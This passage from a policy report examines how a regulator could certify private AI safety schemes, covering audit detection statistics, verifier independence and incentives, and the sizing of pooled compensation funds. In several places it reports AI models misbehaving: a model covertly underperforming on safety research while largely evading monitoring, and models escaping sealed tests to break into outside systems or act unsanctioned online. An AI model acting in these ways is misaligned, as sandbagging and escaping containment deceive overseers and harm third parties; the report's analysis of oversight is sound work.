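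Breaches of the rules are more common than catastrophes, so the regulator might hope to compare detection rates instead. In the Prairie Scheme example, two independent audits found 58% of lasting breaches and the Illinois audit found 50%. A statistician would want enough breaches to have an 80% chance of noticing a difference that size, with only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there were no difference. The number needed under each scheme is roughly:

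*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

Here *a* and *b* are the two detection rates, and 7.85 reflects the chosen error rates. With *a* = 0.5775 (the 58% before rounding) and *b* = 0.5, *n* is about 650. Somebody must have learned of these breaches without relying on the audits, because otherwise nobody could count the ones the auditors missed. If the regulator found ten serious breaches a year under each scheme through its own inspections, the comparison would take 65 years.

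The regulator would detect a very bad scheme much sooner. About 40 known breaches under each scheme are enough to distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 22%, the share of deficient hospitals that the Joint Commission appeared to catch. The regulator can realistically hope to identify very poor auditing, but not to rank two decent schemes.

The condition suggested for the Prairie Scheme has the same weakness. It would require the second audit to find at least 23% of the breaches the first one missed. If the second audit finds five out of 20, the estimate is 25%, which passes, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The regulator should investigate if the figure is low, and be slow to treat a figure slightly above 23% as proof.

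It could collect data faster by planting breaches. If a developer agreed, it might switch off a safeguard on an isolated copy of a model, or leave a required approval out of a set of test records, and see whether the auditors noticed. It would learn more from fifty planted breaches than from several years of waiting for real ones. But planted breaches might be easier to find than breaches that somebody is trying to hide, so the results would probably overstate how well the auditors detect real ones.

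The regulator can't remove all uncertainty, so it has to decide who bears what remains. The applicant is asking to replace a law that already applies, so weak evidence should normally count against the certificate.

### Why AI is harder to inspect than a hospital

Unlike a fire alarm, an AI model might work less well because someone is studying safety. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its most capable models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The company's monitoring mostly missed the behavior.

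OpenAI studied research tasks rather than tests for dangerous abilities, but the finding matters to a certifying regulator for two reasons. First, a model that does badly on a test of cyberattack skills may lack those skills, or it may have them and not use them. Second, verifiers who use AI to help with audits could receive poor safety work without realising it. OpenAI measured the problem by giving the model matched tasks framed in different ways. Verifiers could use the same method, although it only reveals differences that testers think to look for.

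Readers of a verifier's report may also have to take its most important findings on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

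Anthropic's reason may be good, and the access was valuable. METR also concluded that month that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which outsiders could hardly have established from published documents. But a regulator can't properly decide that a scheme is equivalent to the law if it knows only that a verifier found the hidden evidence persuasive. The regulator should be able to read that evidence itself, under strict security if necessary, even when the public can't.

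AI systems also change faster than hospitals do. The hospital comparison assumed that a deficiency the state found had usually been there for up to 60 days, which is reasonable for missing emergency lights, but an AI developer can alter a safeguard for all its users in an afternoon. If it releases six versions of a model in a year and the yearly audit tests one, the other five reach the public without that test. Frequent changes also make the statistical problem worse, because the regulator needs years of results and the older results come from models nobody uses any more.

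A hospital changes after an inspection, but an AI developer can keep the exact model, safeguard settings and logs that an auditor examined. The regulator could then repeat the audit on the same version months later, which would largely answer the complaint that the two audits took place at different times. A certificate should require participants to keep these copies securely and to tell their verifiers about any change large enough to make the last results unreliable.

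### The level of assurance a certificate needs

An "independent audit" of a developer could mean that someone spent two weeks testing one model or that a team worked inside the company all year. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At each higher level, they get deeper access and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

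The scale measures how much to trust an audit's findings, so even a level 4 audit doesn't by itself show that the rules are any good.

Level 2 seems the right minimum for a certificate that replaces only the Illinois audit. Illinois auditors can see unredacted documents and must assess the whole company's internal controls, which goes well beyond a short examination of one system. A level 1 scheme would therefore offer less than the audit it replaced.

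A certificate should require level 3 if it deems participants to comply with most of the act, or if it accepts constant evaluation as a substitute for missing rules. Accepting that substitute makes the operator's case depend on verifiers noticing changes between yearly audits and finding things the developer hasn't told them. Few schemes are likely to qualify soon, since Brundage and his co-authors treated level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Requiring level 4 would go too far, because the Illinois audit itself falls well short of it.

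## Choosing and supervising the verifiers

A verifier with full access can still be lenient with a developer. Under nearly all arrangements now in law or proposed, the developer picks the verifier and pays its fees. A regulator that grants certificates based on verifiers' findings therefore has to consider what reason they have to report bad news about a client.

Letting developers choose their verifiers can do harm even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous, and any competent verifier has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the developer has to use one particular verifier, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can quietly try three verifiers and use whichever report it likes best, and the verifiers err independently, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A regulator can prevent this fairly easily by making participants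 register each audit before it begins and hand over every result, including drafts from verifiers they dismissed.

It's harder to deal with verifiers who go easy on a developer to keep its business. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies, as CalMatters reported. METR is a non-profit, so this pressure doesn't come only from a wish for profit. Evaluators also need access to the companies to do their work.

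### Regulatory markets

The best-known case for letting companies choose their verifiers is Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI. They proposed that governments set the results they want and require companies to buy regulation from licensed private regulators, which could be businesses or non-profits. A private regulator would write detailed rules, monitor its clients and penalise violations, so it would act as both scheme operator and verifier.

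The government might set a numerical limit, such as on how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving vehicles. It would audit the private regulators against this standard and revoke the licences of those that did badly. This differs from self-regulation because companies could choose their regulator but not the standard it had to meet.

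Hadfield and Clark's latest version of the idea, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), presents it as a way around two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules quickly, and if they leave the details to industry, unelected people decide how much risk the public should bear. Competition between private regulators would draw money and talent into better methods of checking. A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software to sample their transactions automatically.

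Frontier AI catastrophes are too rare to judge private regulators by, so the government would have to use something it can measure more often, such as the share of known breaches the regulators find.

California's SB 813 adopts only part of the proposal. The state will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), but it doesn't set an outcome they must achieve, and no developer has to hire one. The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, lists what the state must consider when deciding whether to suspend or end a designation, including conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The list doesn't mention repeated failures to spot dangers, although these might count as conduct that calls a verifier's competence into question.

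### Payments that encourage care

How private regulators are paid partly determines whether they compete to be careful or lenient. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of a regulatory market to examine which payments would encourage care. The paper uses no data from real verifiers.

The model has 50 AI companies and 50 private regulators. A government outside the market sets the payments. Each private regulator chooses to be careful or lax. Being careful costs one extra unit of money, which pays for better tools and staff. In the main example, a careful regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and a lax one has no chance.

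The companies race to develop a valuable AI system, and they can see how careful their regulator is before deciding how safe to be. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some take them only when the regulator is careful. In the example, skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast but creates a 60% risk of a disaster that would make it lose the prize. A company caught skipping precautions must slow to half the speed of a safe one. With these numbers, unsupervised companies would skip precautions, even though they would be better off as a group if all of them took precautions.

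In the model, regulators and companies mostly copy peers who are earning more, and occasionally one tries something different. The model calculates how they behave in the long run.

A flat payment to every private regulator achieves nothing, because the lax ones still save the extra unit. Bova and his co-authors therefore compared two conditional payments. A "bounty" pays a private regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every private regulator but takes the money back from any that lets an unsafe company through. The table shows what a private regulator earns after costs if the payment is 1.2 units.

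| How the companies behave | Bounty: careful | Bounty: lax | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take precautions | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never take precautions | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Take precautions only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, lax regulators do better whatever the companies do. A careful regulator deters its clients from unsafe behavior and then has nobody to catch, so it stops investing and the unsafe behavior returns. In the long run, the companies act as if there were no regulatory market.

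The vigilant incentive works when companies respond to the regulator's effort, as in the bottom row. The careful regulator's clients behave and it keeps its payment. The lax regulator's clients misbehave and it loses everything. For this to happen, the payment has to satisfy:

payment > *c* ÷ (1 − *l*²)

Here *c* is the extra cost of being careful and *l* is the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe company anyway. The chance is squared because two companies are racing and the regulator keeps its money only if it catches both. If *c* is 1 and *l* is zero, any payment above 1 unit is enough. If a lax regulator caught half of unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33 units.

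The vigilant incentive has weaknesses too. When companies always take precautions, a lax regulator earns one unit more than a careful one, so regulators grow complacent until some company takes advantage. Careful regulators lose money when companies never take precautions, because their chance of catching both racing companies is only 36%. Some private regulators therefore stay lax and some companies stay unsafe even in the long run. Larger payments would reduce this, but in the model they also cause regulators to slow companies down when the risk was worth taking.

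Regulatory markets do better than direct government regulation in the model for much the same reason. A government agency with the same 60% detection rate deters more unsafe behavior than the market does, but it holds back more companies whose risks were worth taking. Bova and colleagues found that holding these companies back matters little when a disaster would do enough harm to people outside the industry, which is the kind of disaster the AI safety laws address. In these cases the market loses most of its advantage in the model, and the argument for it depends on private regulators being better than the government at finding danger. Hadfield and Clark think they would be, but Bova and colleagues assume the two are equally good.

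Another assumption is that the government always finds out when a private regulator has missed something. If it found out only a quarter of the time, a lax regulator would keep its payment three times out of four, and the payment would have to exceed 4 units instead of 1. A government that wants to pay private regulators for vigilance therefore needs its own inspectors.

The model also matches each company to a private regulator, so a company can't leave a careful regulator for a lax one, as it could in a real regulatory market. Bova and his co-authors expect that companies would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favorably, but they didn't model this.

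### The credit rating agencies

In July 2026, the policy analyst Keller Scholl raised an objection that centers on switching verifiers, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. His main evidence is the credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages for investors and paid an agency to rate each package. If somebody at one agency thought a package didn't deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. Many AAA packages turned out to be far riskier than their ratings suggested.

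The agencies had government approval, as licensed AI verifiers would. Scholl argues that they went along because the punishment for bad ratings came years later and was never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, while refusing would have lost them business immediately. As a more recent example, he cites the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, who paid a fine of just $745,000.

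The incentive he describes is easy to write down. A verifier makes money by being lenient unless:

*m* × *P* > *C* + *D*

Leniency is unprofitable for a verifier when *mP* > *C* + *D*. *C* is what the verifier saves by doing less work, and *D* is the profit from clients that leniency attracts or keeps. *m* is the chance that somebody discovers what the verifier missed, and *P* is what the verifier then loses. Suppose leniency saves $1 million, brings in $4 million of profit and has a 10% chance of discovery. The penalty has to exceed $50 million to make leniency unprofitable. If the client couldn't choose its verifier, *D* would be zero and the penalty would only have to exceed $10 million. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% would also lower the threshold to $10 million, even if the client could still choose.

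Scholl adds that buyers may not correct the problem. A building's buyer wants strict fire inspections because a fire could destroy the building. But a business buying an AI system may prefer a lightly checked one with more features, since other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. This makes AI a worse case than credit ratings, where investors who relied on bad ratings lost their own money.

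In their original proposal, Clark and Hadfield used the rating agencies as an example of the limits of private regulation. They also discussed more hopeful cases, including private certifiers of medical devices, and argued that governments could design the market to limit capture and collusion. The rating agencies therefore don't refute the case for regulatory markets, but they show that licensing verifiers is not enough.

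Scholl was replying to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813. According to Scholl, Freedman argues that verifiers working to government-defined standards could "insulate the facts" about a model from the "coercive choices" of politics. Politicians would decide how much danger is acceptable, and the verifiers would find out how dangerous a model is. Scholl thinks such insulation is fanciful, and points out that vaccines have become a political issue even though they are safe.

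Recent events give Freedman's worry some support. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Independent verifiers might be better protected from that kind of pressure. But Freedman's argument, at least as Scholl presents it, is about pressure from politicians, while the rating agencies gave in to the clients who paid them.

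### What the independence rules cover

California and Illinois have written rules to keep verifiers independent of developers. Those rules mostly cover payments made during an audit.

| | Who approves the verifier | Who picks it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | State agency designates IVOs that apply | Developer | Fees at market rates that don't depend on the result; no operational or management dependence |
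| California AB 1405 (law) | Auditor must register from 2029 | Developer | No interest likely to impair objectivity; no review of its own earlier work; 12-month rule for former staff |
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Auditor must meet conditions in the statute | Developer | No financial interest in either direction; pay can't depend on the result |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Federal government licenses it | Developer | Government can revoke the licence if methods become obsolete |
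| California expert report (proposal) | State licenses it | Possibly the state | State can revoke the licence for lack of independence or expertise |

AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning anyone to check work that person was responsible for at the developer in the previous 12 months. Without this rule, an engineer could leave a company in March and audit their own safeguards in April. An auditor who hopes to be hired by a developer also has a reason to please it, so a certificate should require a similar gap before a participant can hire anyone who has audited it.

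According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the law also requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must describe the limits of the audit and how the developer should fix what the auditor found. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the attorney general.

AB 1405 also has a small deemed-compliance provision, under which licensed accountants in good standing with the state's accountancy board count as meeting some of the bill's independence and reporting requirements. This is sensible for independence, because accountants already work under strict professional rules. But a license in good standing doesn't show that an accountant can judge the quality of a test for biological weapons knowledge.

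AB 1405 regulates audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities under a private scheme's own rules may not be covered, so a regulator shouldn't assume that everyone who works for a scheme has had to register.

The larger gap is that verifiers depend on repeat business. Both SB 813 and the Illinois law forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but neither guarantees that the auditor will be hired again. Suppose a verifier has five clients that each pay $2 million a year. Even if it charges fixed fees and follows every rule, it knows that a harsh report may cost it a fifth of its income next year. A scheme could reduce this pressure by appointing each verifier for three years, on a contract that the participant can't cancel without the regulator's consent, and then replacing the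 verifier.

### Dates, and who is available to do the work

Most of this system doesn't exist yet. After a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, moved the deadline for the state's IVO criteria from January 1, 2028 to May 1, 2027. It also directed the Government Operations Agency to set up the auditor registry by December 1, 2027. Unregistered auditors can keep working until January 1, 2029. Newsom will have left office before any of these dates, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will have to make sure the agency meets its deadlines.

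Illinois developers need auditors from January 2028, which leaves little time to learn which verifiers are good. Designated IVOs must report every year on their methods, funding and any governance changes, but the first report isn't due until at least 12 months after designation. Even an IVO that California designated on May 1, 2027 wouldn't have to report before May 2028.

California won't have an official list of AI auditors until the registry opens. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators, but that number is a poor guide to how many organisations could audit a frontier developer. The work needs an unusual range of skills. In guidelines for policymakers, Matt O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology call for experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and for auditors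 to examine a company's internal incentives as well as its technology.

Meanwhile, demand for verifiers is rising. The six companies that signed the White House accord promised third-party evaluations and external audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Thorough investigations are also expensive. METR's inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI had paid for the inquiry's credits. This doesn't mean that METR's findings were biased, but a verifier that relies on a developer's credits can't easily continue if the developer stops providing them, and few verifiers could pay such bills themselves.

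Governments aren't well placed to fill the gap. The federal testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. The token bill alone for 25 inquiries as expensive as METR's would use up its budget. Yet under the draft Great American AI Act, the centre would supervise the country's licensed verifiers. Unless Congress gave it more money and staff, it would probably have to judge the verifiers from their paperwork.

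A shortage of verifiers also makes it harder to punish bad ones. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. An AI regulator with three qualified verifiers would lose a third of its capacity by revoking one licence, and some participants might have nobody to audit them. The verifiers would know this, so the regulator needs penalties it can use more often, such as making a verifier repay its fee for an audit that missed something serious, or barring it from new clients for a year. Repayment would work much like the vigilant incentive in the model.

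### Letting the state assign verifiers

The California report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (November 2026) recommends that the state license verifiers and consider assigning them to developers. Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on it, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Much of the plan resembles a regulatory market, since the state would set the standards and licensed organisations would turn them into tests. But if the state assigned the verifiers, developers would no longer choose among them, and that choice was supposed to make verifiers compete.

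Verifiers would also give the state unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would avoid a gap in the Illinois law, which lets developers redact the audit reports that officials receive. The California proposal will become binding only if the legislature passes it.

Scholl argues that random assignment, one remedy discussed for the rating agencies, would end competition among AI verifiers and remove their reason to develop better methods. He's right about a pure lottery, where a poor verifier gets as much work as a good one. But the state could let verifiers compete for its approval instead of the developers'. It could plant breaches with developers' agreement, record what share each verifier finds, and give more assignments to those that find the largest share.

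The state would have to be careful about what it rewarded. Bova and his co-authors warn that a reputation system can become a bounty if verifiers build their reputations by catching companies. Verifiers would then do badly when their clients behaved well, and might exaggerate small problems. Planted breaches avoid this problem because the state can keep supplying them however well developers behave.

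Assigning verifiers also requires changing how they are paid, because a developer that negotiates the fee can still punish a strict verifier by offering less. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pool the money for evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Each participant's share could depend on its revenue, so that it would pay the same whether its verifier was strict or lenient.

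The California report's fee proposal could work against this. It would put a surcharge on what AI companies pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a public computing project. If the surcharge were 10%, a developer would pay an extra $500,000 on a $5 million audit but only $100,000 on a $1 million one. That would widen the price gap between thorough and quick audits. A charge based on revenue could raise the same amount without widening the gap.

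People who study evaluations disagree about how compulsory checking affects the quality of evaluations. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from staging tests just to reassure the public. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues found that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then struggle to win support for deeper changes. Both effects seem likely. A certificate would make audits a condition of a legal benefit, so the regulator should expect some participants to do only what it requires. It should therefore state clearly what access a verifier must have.

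Access will matter even more if the state chooses the verifier, because a developer has less reason to help one it didn't pick. The researchers who signed the September letter want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own safety staff and full control over what they publish. They also want companies to let in more than one evaluation group. A certified scheme could include all three requirements in its contracts. If a participant then refused to show something to its verifier, the verifier should have to tell the regulator immediately instead of mentioning it in a report months later.

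## Calculating how much a pooled fund must hold

A fund that pays verifiers has roughly the same expenses every year, but one that compensates victims might pay nothing for ten years and then owe $1 billion. If a scheme's application relies on a compensation fund, the regulator has to decide in advance how much money would be enough.

A scheme needs a pooled fund for obligations that may come due when a participant can't or won't pay. The most expensive of these is compensation. People who win a lawsuit against a bankrupt developer may get very little, and if a certificate has limited their right to sue, the fund may be their only source of compensation. Participants can follow most of the scheme's other rules, such as reporting incidents and admitting evaluators, out of their ordinary budgets.

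Urgent work after an incident also needs money quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test and broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the dispute. A fund could pay for such work first and recover the money from the responsible company later.

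A scheme may also have to keep monitoring a model after its developer has failed, because customers or a buyer may still be using it. This monitoring is much easier to budget for. If a verifier charges $2 million a year, five years costs $10 million.

### What AI laws say about reserves

Neither the Illinois law nor California's SB 813 requires anyone to hold a reserve or buy insurance. The Illinois law makes large developers pay yearly fees, but these cover only the state's cost of running the act. Civil penalties go to a fund connected with the attorney general's office, not to victims. The act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights unchanged.

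Other AI laws and bills seem to have the same gap. CSIS describes Connecticut's new pilot for licensing independent verification organizations, a similar bill in Ohio and the draft Great American AI Act, but mentions no reserve or insurance duty in any of them. Chinese guidelines from March 2026 call for a national system of risk reserves, but their purpose is to make insurance for AI and other priority technologies easier to get. The European Parliament asked in 2020 for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission left this out of the directive it proposed in 2022, then withdrew the proposal in 2025.

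Some narrower laws do require cover. California's Vehicle Code, for example, requires manufacturers of driverless cars to show that they could pay $5 million in damages.

A scheme with no fund is no worse than the Illinois law when the two are compared line by line. The regulator should still require a fund if the certificate would weaken injured people's claims, or if the operator wants the fund to make up for a weakness elsewhere in the scheme.

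### Five developers with one fund

The *expected loss* is the average yearly cost over the long run, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible loss by its yearly chance and adding the results. The *reserve* is the money a fund keeps available to pay claims. A *solvency standard* limits the chance that a year's losses will exceed the reserve. The EU's Solvency II insurance rules require enough capital to cover losses in all but one year in 200, a 0.5% chance of falling short each year. Insurers account separately for the claims they expect and the capital that protects them against worse years, but this example combines the two.

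Suppose five developers share a fund, and each has a 2% chance every year of causing a $1 billion loss. The $1 billion is the damage figure in Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk, while the 2% is only an assumption. The expected loss is:

5 × 0.02 × $1 billion = $100 million a year

A fund holding $100 million would run out at the first loss. If the losses are independent, the chance of a year with no losses is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, and the chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or about 9.2%. Two or more losses occur in 0.4% of years, so a $1 billion fund meets the one-in-200 standard.

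Without the pool, each developer would need its own $1 billion to meet that standard, because its 2% chance of loss is above 0.5%. Pooling cuts the total from $5 billion to $1 billion, or $200 million each.

Now suppose the danger comes entirely from one flaw that all five developers share, with a 2% chance each year of causing all five losses together. The expected loss is still $100 million (0.02 × $5 billion), but the fund must hold $5 billion. Each developer has to contribute as much as it would have needed alone, so pooling saves nothing.

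The truth could easily lie between these extremes. In the table, the chance of a shared event varies, while each developer's total risk stays at 2% and the expected loss stays at $100 million.

| Yearly chance of an event that hits all five | Chance that the year's losses exceed $1 billion | Fund needed for the one-in-200 standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38% | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.45% | $1 billion |
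| 0.4% | 0.65% | $2 billion |
| 0.6% | 0.79% | $5 billion |
| 2% | 2% | $5 billion |

The requirement rises to $5 billion if the chance of a shared event is above 0.5% a year. Two experts who put that chance at 0.4% and 0.6% would nearly agree, and evidence is unlikely to show which is right, but the first would ask for $2 billion and the second for $5 billion.

The sudden jump comes from a weakness in the standard, which limits how often a fund falls short but not by how much. With a 0.4% chance of a shared event, a $2 billion fund passes, even though victims would be $3 billion short if the event happened. The regulator should therefore ask how much would go unpaid in the worst plausible case. It should also remember that a 0.5% chance each year becomes nearly 5% over ten years.

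Collecting the money gradually is risky too. If the five developers each paid in only their expected loss of $20 million per year, they would need ten years to build up $1 billion, ignoring interest. Even if their risks were independent, the chance of at least one loss in that time would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

### Why the losses may come together

A flaw in one developer's model could produce thousands of claims, because many businesses run the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies provide the models for more than 80% of deployments. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and the co-authors include people from insurers, universities and AI developers. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could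 build up across different types of insurance.

This concentration makes one developer's loss larger. How much the pool must hold depends more on whether several developers have losses in the same year. They might, since they train their models in broadly similar ways and rent computers from some of the same suppliers. A criminal who finds a way around one model's safeguards will presumably also try it on the others.

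Events in the summer of 2026 also make independence look doubtful. Shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a similar test. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. CSIS notes that none of these breakouts did substantial real-world harm, and similar failures can have different causes. But in the five-developer example, a regulator who assumed independence would put $4 billion of victims' compensation at risk.

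The 2% figure is no easier to justify. As calculated earlier, a record of 20 developer-years without a catastrophe is consistent with a yearly risk of up to about 14%. At 14%, the five-developer fund would need to hold $3 billion even if the losses were fully independent.

Claims data also goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an AI agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents three years ago could finish tasks only about one five-hundredth as long as today's agents can. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers supplement claims data with tests of current systems. Such tests seem useful for deciding which participants should pay more, but nobody knows how to turn a test score into the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss.

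The size of the loss is also uncertain, since Illinois's definition has no upper limit. Trout and his co-authors discuss a disaster with $100 billion in direct damage, which is twenty times what even the $5 billion fund would hold.

### The American nuclear pool

The owners of American nuclear power plants have shared catastrophic liability for decades under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each owner buys private insurance for its own site. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the owners of all the reactors in the pool must contribute through retrospective calls, which are demands for money made after a loss.

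The amounts below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Source of money | Who pays | Most it can provide for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance bought in advance | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective calls | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
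| 5% surcharge on the calls | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No set amount |

The industry could therefore have to pay about $16.3 billion for one accident, but hardly any of that money is set aside in advance. This is cheap for the owners, who can use their money for other things until an accident happens. The disadvantage is that collecting the full amount would take about seven years, because the calls can't exceed $24.7 million per reactor in any year.

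The calls are untested in practice. The costliest accident so far, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, led to about $71 million in payments, which the first layer of insurance covered. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, money from that layer was available by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area.

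Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy because the owners don't pay for the worst accidents they could cause. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion, roughly half that amount.

Suppose a reactor had a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident causing $90 billion in damage, about $74 billion of it above the limit. The expected cost of the uncovered damage, and so the value of the subsidy, would be about $740,000 a year. The average insurance premium for a single-reactor site is $1.1 million a year, so the limit would benefit the owner considerably.

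Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, possibly sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. Owners must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Trout and colleagues add that the government has made a modest profit from the system. This is weak evidence against a subsidy, since insurers of rare disasters make a profit until one happens.

A similar pool for AI would be more fragile. If one reactor's owner couldn't pay its call, the nuclear pool would lose about 1% of the money, but a pool of five developers would lose 20% if one of them couldn't pay. After a nuclear accident, most owners could probably keep selling electricity while they paid, whereas a flaw shared across AI systems might hit every developer just as the calls arrived. Trout and colleagues warn that a serious AI failure could also drive investors away from the industry.

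AI losses would also be harder to attribute. CSIS points out that nuclear reactors are at known sites, while AI models run inside the systems of many businesses. Lawyers could argue for years about whether thousands of losses came from one event. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over roughly $1.4 billion in losses from a 2017 cyberattack and didn't settle until January 2024. An AI pool therefore needs a precise definition of the event that triggers payment and a named official who decides whether it has occurred.

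### What developers can insure

Insurers do not sell enough cover for participants to buy insurance instead of building a fund. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, and specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. In the five-developer example, $300 million would be more than enough for one developer's $200 million share of a fund sized for independent failures, if the policy covered such losses. A common flaw would raise that share to $1 billion, more than three times OpenAI's reported cover.

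The shortage is at least partly due to limited supply. In the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the head of the AI insurer Testudo says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

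Insurers' main fear is again that many losses will occur at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of linked claims from a single faulty model, according to *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article.

Many insurers are securing the right to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. They had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer that files an exclusion might not use it.

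Insurers are also introducing new AI cover. Cowbell will start selling a separate AI liability policy to small and medium-sized businesses in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars whom CSIS cites, think fears that AI is uninsurable are exaggerated and that a specialist market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about ordinary business losses, but a regulator can infer little from policies for small firms about whether anyone will insure a frontier developer against a catastrophe.

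### Would insurance make developers more careful?

Gabriel Weil, one of the law professors who criticised Illinois's SB 3444, wants the law to require liability insurance. He argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) that this would make insurers back their judgments about risk with their own capital. An insurer that misses a danger has to pay the claims, whereas a verifier may lose its licence years later.

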